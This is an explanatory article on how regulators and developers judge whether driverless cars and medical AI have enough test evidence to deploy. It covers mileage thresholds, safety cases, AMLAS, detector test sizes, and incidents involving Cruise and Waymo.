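Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act mostly don't apply to cars, which the Act leaves to separate vehicle laws. One of these, the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, comes closer than most rules to requiring a specific death rate. It suggests 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation as a possible criterion. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Under the zero-failure rule, a manufacturer would need about 900 million miles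 without a death to show this directly. The rate is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. In practice, the rate is a target that the manufacturer can argue it meets by combining evidence from simulation, track tests and road driving.

### American roads

Justia's *California Code of Regulations* explains that, under US federal law, a manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards or obtains an exemption. These standards cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags. The federal government does not test how well driverless cars drive, so a car can meet all the standards and still be bad at detecting pedestrians.

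The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve automated driving software before it is deployed, so most federal evidence about how well a system drives comes after it is on the road. A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, with the most serious due within days. Since June 2025, companies have generally had to report minor crashes only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA can investigate a pattern of failures and seek a recall.

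#### California's mileage thresholds

California requires a permit for autonomous vehicles. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes three stages in the rules adopted on 28 April. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy its vehicles commercially.

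California's rules set a minimum number of test miles for each stage. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the lower minimums for slow vehicles, and California DMV's *Order to Adopt* gives the number of miles a company needs to change the operating conditions in an existing deployment permit.

| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver | Driverless miles before deployment | Miles to change a permit's conditions |
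| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary car | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

Truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles for a stage in other states if they supply the reports California requires.

These thresholds are much too low to show that a car is safer than a human driver. In the IIHS study, human drivers had about four reportable crashes per million miles. A fleet with the same crash rate would have about an 82% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. A crash-free record of that length shows, with 95% confidence, only that the fleet has fewer than 60 crashes per million miles, almost 15 times the human rate. It shows practically nothing about the death rate, because the zero-failure rule requires 5,500 times as many miles for deaths.

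California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), written when the department proposed the rules, explains that the department would not rely solely on the minimum mileage and would decide each application on all the evidence. The required miles are better understood as a minimum amount of experience in the places where the company wants to operate.

Some of the other evidence can reveal problems sooner than crashes do. An application to deploy driverless cars must include the past year's hard-braking events and times when a vehicle became immobilised, along with the crash reports the company sent to NHTSA. If a car gets stuck once every 5,000 miles, 50,000 miles will produce about ten examples, which is enough to investigate the causes but not to estimate how often the car will hurt someone.

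The company must also submit a description of its safety case, which the DMV can discuss with outside experts. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* (2025), the marked-up text of the rules, also requires the company to certify that it has tested its vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe to deploy. The DMV still has to approve the application. Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the new rules don't change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

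### The careful human driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. In 2025 the government said it planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

Matching a careful driver is a higher standard than matching the average driver. It is also harder to test, because there are no mileage records for careful drivers alone. Even Waymo's crash record doesn't directly show that its cars meet this standard, because it is compared with that of average traffic.

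One solution is to define what a careful driver would do in a particular situation. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, includes a model of how a competent driver reacts when another car cuts in. This imaginary driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, then needs 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. From 60 kilometres an hour, the driver would need about 42 metres to stop. Engineers can calculate which cut-ins this driver could handle without crashing and check that the car can handle them too.

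The model of a careful driver allows an exact comparison when another vehicle cuts in, but a self-driving car in a city also has to deal with children near parked vans, confusing roadworks and police officers directing traffic. Nobody has an equally simple model for all of these situations.

#### The new UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems. UN News (2026) reported that a system must match or exceed a competent human driver. Manufacturers must provide evidence of this from simulation, track tests and real-world trials. The rules also require vehicles to record safety-related data.

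The UN adopted two versions of the rules because countries approve cars differently. UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. A parallel Global Technical Regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026) also works for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The United States supported the rules, but NHTSA would have to go through its own rulemaking before they changed federal requirements.

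Neither version sets a single pass mark for the comparison with a human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft technical regulation relied on a safety case instead of a single performance measure. At a meeting in March, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on safety cases, companies' safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs.

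This flexibility means that two national authorities could reach different decisions about the same evidence. UN experts have been preparing guidance to make their interpretations more consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft that was due for review in September. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, but authorities will need time to learn how to apply them. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules are the start of a regulatory framework and don't definitively validate the technology.

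### How a safety case works

A safety case connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The main claim might be that a robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk on dry city streets below 40 miles an hour. The developer divides this into smaller claims, for example, that the car detects pedestrians in time and that it stops safely if a camera fails. The developer must then explain why the smaller claims are enough to support the main one, and give evidence for each, such as a test result or an engineering analysis.

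California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for vehicle testing requires a company's evidence to cover faults in the equipment, weaknesses in the intended design, the safety of the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company must also describe how it tests for both known dangerous situations and ones it has not yet identified. A high score from a pedestrian detector would be only a small part of the required evidence.

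Safety cases are useful because they let a reviewer find weak steps in the developer's argument, including assumptions that a table of test scores wouldn't reveal. For example, if the developer assumes that a laser scanner will catch most of the pedestrians the camera misses, the safety case should state that assumption and give evidence for it.

The main danger is that developers write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious dangers. A safety case is poor evidence if nobody seriously tries to disprove it, even if it is long and fills in every heading a regulator asks for. Independent reviewers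 can reduce this problem if they have enough time, expertise and access to challenge the argument.

### From data to evidence with AMLAS

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for writing the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published the guidance in 2021. It has six stages:

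1. The team describes the whole system and its operating conditions, and works out how the model could contribute to a hazard.
2. It turns the resulting safety requirement into measurable requirements for the model, covering both performance and robustness to changes such as poor light.
3. It writes requirements for the data, collects the data and checks whether they meet those requirements.
4. It trains the model, tests it internally and records why it chose that design.
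5. It verifies the model with separate data that the developers have not used.
6. It puts the model into the complete system, tests it again and plans how to handle wrong outputs and changed conditions.

The team writes an argument for each stage and goes back to an earlier stage if the evidence is too weak. The training data requirement falls mainly under stages 3 and 4, and most of the evidence required for the model falls under stage 5.

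In stage 3, the team considers four properties of the data.

| Property | Meaning | Example for a pedestrian detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | The data match the intended use | Images come from the car's own type of camera on city streets |
| Complete | They cover the necessary range of conditions | They include children and wheelchair users, by day and at night |
| Accurate | The labels and measurements are correct | Each box ends at the person's feet, so the distance is right |
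| Balanced | Each important condition has enough examples | Night images are numerous, even if most journeys are by day |

These properties can conflict. A balanced test set may contain a much higher share of night scenes than the car will meet on the road, so the average score on the test set won't match the average on the road. To estimate the road average, the team has to weight the result for each condition by how common it is on the road, and it should also report each result separately.

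Under AMLAS, developers have no access to the verification data, as with any held-out test set, and use separate internal test data while improving the model.

AMLAS also requires the team to state the limits of its claims. A team with no images of snow, for example, can't claim that its detector works in snow. AMLAS doesn't specify how many images to collect or how accurate the detector must be, so the team still needs a learning curve to estimate the number of images and a hazard analysis to set the required accuracy.

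#### Other standards for driving

Three industry standards cover more of the vehicle or its development. None sets a general accuracy for detecting pedestrians.

UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle. Koopman led its original drafting. The standard lists hazards and topics that a developer must consider, from sensors to maintenance, and requires independent assessment. The developer must also choose measurements that can reveal when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. For example, if the case assumes that the car rarely gets stuck on railway crossings, the developer should count how often it does.

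ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a detector may work as designed and still mistake a person on a poster for a pedestrian. The standard classifies situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers fix or avoid the hazards they know about, then look for evidence that few unknown ones remain. The Good-Turing estimate of how often new kinds of hazard appear could be part of that evidence.

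ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It covers the life of a data set, from deciding what it should contain to checking it and keeping it up to date. A team could use AMLAS to structure its argument about a detector and ISO/PAS 8800 to plan the work behind it, then include the result in a UL 4600 safety case for the car.

### A pedestrian detector, from hazard to test

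Suppose a company wants its car to drive on city streets at up to 30 miles an hour. The hazard is that someone steps onto the road and the car does not brake.

At that speed the car travels 13.4 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 22 metres to stop. The engineers add a small margin and decide that the detector must recognise a pedestrian by 25 metres. The camera takes ten images a second, so it takes five as the car approaches from 32 metres to 25. If the detector fails to recognise the pedestrian in all five, the engineers call it a dangerous miss.

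They next decide how often this can happen. Suppose the company's target is no more than one failure to brake per 10 million miles, and a pedestrian makes hard braking necessary once every 10,000 miles. The car will have 1,000 such encounters in 10 million miles, so it may fail in only one of them. If a laser scanner catches 90% of the pedestrians the camera misses, the camera may have a dangerous miss in up to 1% of encounters:

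1% × (1 − 90%) = 0.1%, or one in 1,000.

The company wants to operate by day, at dusk and at night, in dry weather and in rain, which gives six conditions. The data must include enough pedestrians in each condition, with different ages, clothing and ways of moving, and the test encounters must come from streets that do not appear in the training data. Recordings of the car passing people at the roadside are suitable because the detector needs to recognise people whether or not they step into the road. The team still has to check that the detector does equally well on people who step into the road.

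To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the team needs 299 encounters without a dangerous miss, or 628 if it allows up to two. Testing each of the six conditions separately therefore takes at least 1,794 encounters, or 3,768 if the team allows up to two misses in each.

The larger test is probably worth the money. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would have a 17% chance of getting through all six tests without a miss. With 628 encounters per condition and two misses allowed in each, it would have an 85% chance of passing all six.

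Suppose the team runs the larger test and finds 12 dangerous misses. Nine are at night in rain, and the other five conditions have at most one each. The overall miss rate is 0.3%, with an upper confidence limit of about 0.5%, so the detector easily passes on average. But the miss rate at night in rain is 1.4%, which is too high.

The safety case can support driving in the other five conditions if the car reliably recognises night rain and stops somewhere safe. To include night rain, the team could collect more images of it and retrain the detector. The team would need new test encounters, because it has already used the old ones to find the weakness. It would also have to test the retrained detector in the five conditions that the old version passed.

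The size of the camera test also depends on the laser scanner. If rain affects both sensors and the scanner detects only half of the pedestrians the camera misses, the camera's permitted miss rate in rain falls from 1% to 0.2%. Showing that the camera meets this limit would take about 1,500 encounters without a miss in each rainy condition, or about 3,100 with two misses allowed. The team therefore has to measure how often both sensors miss the same person before it can set the size of the camera test.

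## When is there enough evidence to deploy?

A developer has enough evidence to deploy once further testing would prevent less harm than delaying deployment would cause. Nobody can measure either amount exactly, but a rough calculation shows which factors the decision depends on.

Suppose a company has a fleet ready to drive a billion miles a year. At the 2025 US rate, ordinary traffic would kill 11 people over that distance. The company thinks its cars would probably halve that number, saving 5.5 lives a year, but they might instead raise it by half. Another year of testing is worthwhile if

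(1 − p) × d × T × H > p × B.

On the right, p is the chance that the cars are safer than human drivers, and B is the number of lives they would then save during the year of delay. On the left, H is the number of extra deaths a year if the cars are dangerous, T is the number of years dangerous cars would stay on the road before the company withdrew them, and d is the chance that the extra testing would reveal the danger first. Here B and H are both 5.5. With d at 50%, the formula gives these results:

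| Time that dangerous cars would stay in use | Test for another year if p is below |
| --- | --- |
| 1 year | 33% |
| 3 years | 60% |
| 10 years | 83% |

Fleet size makes no difference, because it changes B and H equally. The formula leaves out the price of the tests, the chance that a safe car fails them, and who bears the risk. Under the first row, a company could release cars that are more likely to be dangerous than safe, which would be hard to defend to anyone injured by them.

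Faulty software probably stays in use longer in much of medicine than in cars. People notice a crash within minutes, but a missed tumour may come to light years later, and people may never connect it with the software. A program may also stay in use after its faults are published. More than 100 organisations still had the first Epic Sepsis Model four years after the Michigan study. For the same level of doubt, a diagnostic program therefore needs more testing before release than a car does.

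The harm from delay is easier to estimate for a system with a long record. If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is fair, stopping its fleet for a year, rather than letting it drive at its spring 2026 pace, would cause about 650 extra injury crashes, around 40 of them serious or fatal.

### The case against waiting for near perfection

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared three policies for selling driverless cars to the public. One allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves (2017) documented the underlying model separately in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. It includes how quickly people adopt the cars, how much more they travel, how fast the cars improve and whether owners can upgrade old ones.

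RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios they examined:

| | Early release | Late release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than human drivers | About 90% better |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

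Few of the extra 520,000 lives would be saved in the first years. If cars that are 10% safer drove 1% of all miles, they would prevent 0.1% of deaths, or about 37 of the 36,640 in 2025. Early release saves more lives mainly because it brings very safe cars into wide use sooner.

The report's conclusion held in nearly all conditions over 15 years and in all of them over 30, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Waiting could at best match early release, and only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. (Kalra's husband was president of a driverless vehicle company at the time. RAND states that he and his employers had no influence on the report.)

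Something close to that implausible case has since happened. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark after 271 million driverless miles, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. Tesla passed 10 billion supervised miles without having a version ready for customers to use unsupervised. Evidently, cars can improve rapidly without wide use, and wide use doesn't guarantee rapid improvement. This weakens the argument for releasing cars that are barely better than people, but it doesn't support holding back a car that is already much better.

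The 10% policy is also hard to apply. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show that it has 10% fewer deaths than human drivers. A regulator who adopted the policy would in practice have to guess which cars met the standard, and some of the approved cars would turn out worse than human drivers. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

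A lower death rate per mile doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, either. Zipper reports Koopman's view that the right measure is deaths per person, because convenient robotaxis will probably increase driving. An 11% increase in driving would cancel the benefit of cars that are 10% safer, though if cars were 80% safer, driving would have to grow to five times its current level. Kalra and Groves included extra travel in their model, so this objection is mostly about how much extra travel to assume.

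#### Who bears the risk?

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that reducing total deaths is not enough if the technology moves risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and driverless cars would kill 50 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 20%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50% without pedestrians having agreed to the added risk.

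Koopman and Widen also point to San Francisco's Tenderloin, a small, poor district where 11 of the fire department's 74 reported robotaxi incidents took place. The district has an unusually large number of emergency calls, which probably explains part of that share.

One reply to this objection is that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either. There is also no sign so far that Waymo's cars have shifted risk onto pedestrians. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, which criticizes the enthusiasts, cites the company's figure of 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. A regulator can address the objection by requiring separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and poorer districts, though enough miles must then be driven to support each result.

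Both sides of the debate also appeal to medicine. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes a doctor, Slotkin, who compares Waymo's record to a trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, gives the opposing argument that nobody would skip a cancer drug's trial because people die of cancer in the meantime, and finds both arguments compelling. But researchers normally stop a trial early under a rule they set in advance, with a stricter threshold than usual. Waymo's injury results would probably meet such a threshold, but its results for deaths don't yet meet the ordinary one.

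### Starting small

A company can start with a small fleet before deploying one that drives a billion miles a year. Suppose it starts with 200 cars that together drive 10 million miles a year and have 50% more injury crashes than Waymo's human benchmark. After a year, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the higher crash rate. By then the cars would have caused about 19 extra injury crashes and, on average, 0.05 extra deaths, if deaths rise in the same proportion. The full fleet would drive the same distance in four days, before anyone had time to investigate the crashes.

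Hospitals can introduce machine learning in stages, roughly as California does with its permits. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic introduced 17 imaging programs that it developed itself. Staff first run a program on a limited scale to check that it receives the right scans and returns results in time. Volunteer radiologists then try it in their ordinary work. If it seems safe and useful, the clinic releases it for general use, usually starting at one site. People still review the output of all 17 programs.

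Many of the problems that Cook and colleagues found afterwards were unrelated to accuracy. One program stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the description attached to them. Another, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often crashed. When it did, specialists had to start from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. A larger test set would not have revealed either problem.

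Staged deployment also lets a developer go back to a more restricted service when it finds a problem. In 2026, Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

### What Cruise's testing missed

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from an investigation Cruise commissioned.

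The taxi had been tracking both the woman and the other car, but its software could not represent a collision between them, and it lost track of her. The taxi braked too late and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. After stopping, it wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over, and it dragged her 20 feet. A side camera showed part of her legs throughout, but the training data apparently contained no such images. She survived with severe injuries.

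Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a car might hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane, though Cruise staff at first called this scenario an "insane hypothetical". Waiting for a fleet to record enough examples would be a terrible way to learn about this hazard. Koopman suggests keeping the car still after any crash with a pedestrian until a person has checked the scene, a much simpler precaution that doesn't require images of trapped pedestrians.

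Cruise kept its cars running after the crash and cited their overall safety record. It showed officials a video but didn't mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its staff. General Motors closed it in December 2024.

Kalra warned in 2017 that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Cruise's collapse partly supports the warning. But Koopman thinks the suspension was arguably more a response to the missing information than to the crash. Waymo also kept driving in the same city.

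### The fault that arrived with an update

Waymo had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. On 20 August it released software that changed how its cars predict other road users' movements. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly treated them as blocking the bus. The feature that makes cars get out of the way already existed, but it caused this behaviour only when combined with the new predictions, so the earlier miles contained no evidence of the fault.

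The company noticed the first case on 22 September through its own monitoring and installed a fix in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, testing the update on a tenth of the fleet would have taken about five months to give a 95% chance of at least one citation. Repeated tests with a school bus would probably have found the fault much sooner, because it was much more common per bus encountered than per mile driven.

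After the fix, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, reports that the worker answered "No" and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The car was right to stop and the remote worker made the mistake, so a safety case that relies on remote staff also needs evidence of how often they are wrong.

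In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a fix. School officials had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citation since March, as *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports. That record is encouraging given how far the cars have driven since, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can illegally pass a bus without getting a citation.

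### How much old evidence supports a new version

Koopman's advice to reset the odometer after a major update would throw away useful evidence, but the school bus fault shows the danger of keeping all of it. A developer can do better by running both versions on the same cases and counting only the disagreements. If the new version is right in b cases where the old one was wrong, and wrong in c cases where the old one was right, then over n cases

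change in accuracy = (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n.

Suppose a hospital runs both versions of a model on the same 400 scans of confirmed cancers. The new version finds six cancers that the old one missed and misses four that the old one found. Sensitivity has risen by half a point, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +2 points. If both versions have a sensitivity near 90%, testing them on separate groups of 400 patients would leave an uncertainty of about four points each way. The old version's trial remains good evidence for the new version to the extent that both versions give the same answers.

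Old cases can be used to compare a new version of a system with the previous one only if they still resemble current cases and the developers did not use them to choose the new version. For cars, replaying old recordings also does not show how other drivers would react to the new behaviour. A change control plan can set out these comparisons in advance, but only for changes that the manufacturer expects to make.

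A model's performance can change when another company updates the software that produces its input data. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (2025) tested the same breast cancer models on ultrasound data from before and after an update to the imaging software. Two models did better with the new software and one did worse.

### Drift and recalls

*High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites an analysis in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and data sets. It cautions that the combinations came from several fields, so the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will get worse. It recommends that departments set warning and stop thresholds in advance and keep a way to return to the previous version.

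A threshold is useful only if the hospital sees enough cases to notice when performance crosses it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a hospital needs about 69 patients with the disease. In breast screening that means about 11,500 women, so a centre that screens 5,000 a year would need more than two years to screen enough women, and longer for the missed cancers to appear. A hospital can detect changes in the inputs much sooner. The Mayo Clinic's system sends an alert when scans arrive from a new model of scanner, so staff can check whether accuracy has fallen.

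Monitoring a program gets harder as fewer people check its work. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that hospitals can't compare a program's reports with radiologists' if no radiologist reads the images. It suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the program cleared. By the zero-failure rule, finding no abnormalities in 300 of these X-rays would show that fewer than 1% of all cleared X-rays contain one.

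Recalls are a cruder signal. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), the study described by the American Hospital Association, covered 950 devices. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, 109 for diagnostic or measurement errors. After adjusting for the type of company, year and specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it. This partly addresses the concern that devices without reported validation dominate the recalls only because there are so many of them.

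*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences between devices, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty was large. Devices that combine software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone, which may explain part of the raw difference.

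The problems most often reported for recalled products concerned how people used the device. Recalls depend on someone noticing a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push for faster launches, though these companies may also have more customers to report problems.

### Who can afford the evidence?

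A trial needs about the same number of patients whether few people or millions will use the product. A $3 million trial adds $3 to the price of each scan if the company sells a million scans, and $300 if it sells 10,000. This puts small firms and products for rare diseases at a disadvantage, even when their software is just as good.

Even with enough money, researchers may not find enough patients with a very rare disease. If one person in 100,000 has it, a country of ten million has about 100 patients, too few for a trial that needs 363. Researchers can recruit in other countries, accept a less precise estimate or rely more on earlier evidence.

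An operator entering a new city has a similar problem. In Atlanta, Waymo needs roughly 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its serious-crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. In a smaller city with the same human crash rate, 50 cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week would take more than five years to cover that distance. The operator will have to rely on results from elsewhere and on more common events, such as minor crashes and hard braking.

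Poorer health systems often have the least money for testing and the most to gain from a working product. In Thailand, where retina specialists are scarce, patients without screening software may wait a long time for a specialist to screen them, or never be screened by one. Delay therefore does more harm there, so it can be reasonable to deploy on less evidence than a hospital with plenty of specialists would want. The software would still need monitoring, because clinics with few specialists are also less likely to notice its mistakes.

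Several projects try to share the work of gathering evidence. Britain's National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database pooled scans from many hospitals and withheld some from developers so that they could be used for testing. The EU helps fund TEF-Health, a network that tests medical AI for companies. Safety Pool, led by the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI, is a shared library of test scenarios for driverless cars. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) examines whether a shared monitoring service for radiology is feasible, so far only in simulation. If 20 screening centres of the size above combined their results, they would reach the necessary 11,500 women in about six weeks instead of more than two years.

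Shared test sets become less reliable if developers can keep submitting new versions and choosing the one that scores best. A public testing service can slow this by keeping the cases secret, limiting the number of attempts and returning only a few overall scores. Pooling results across sites can hide a problem at one of them, so each clinic still needs a small check of its own. If the software rejects 20 of a clinic's first 100 eye photographs, the true rejection rate there is probably between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to show that the clinic has a problem.
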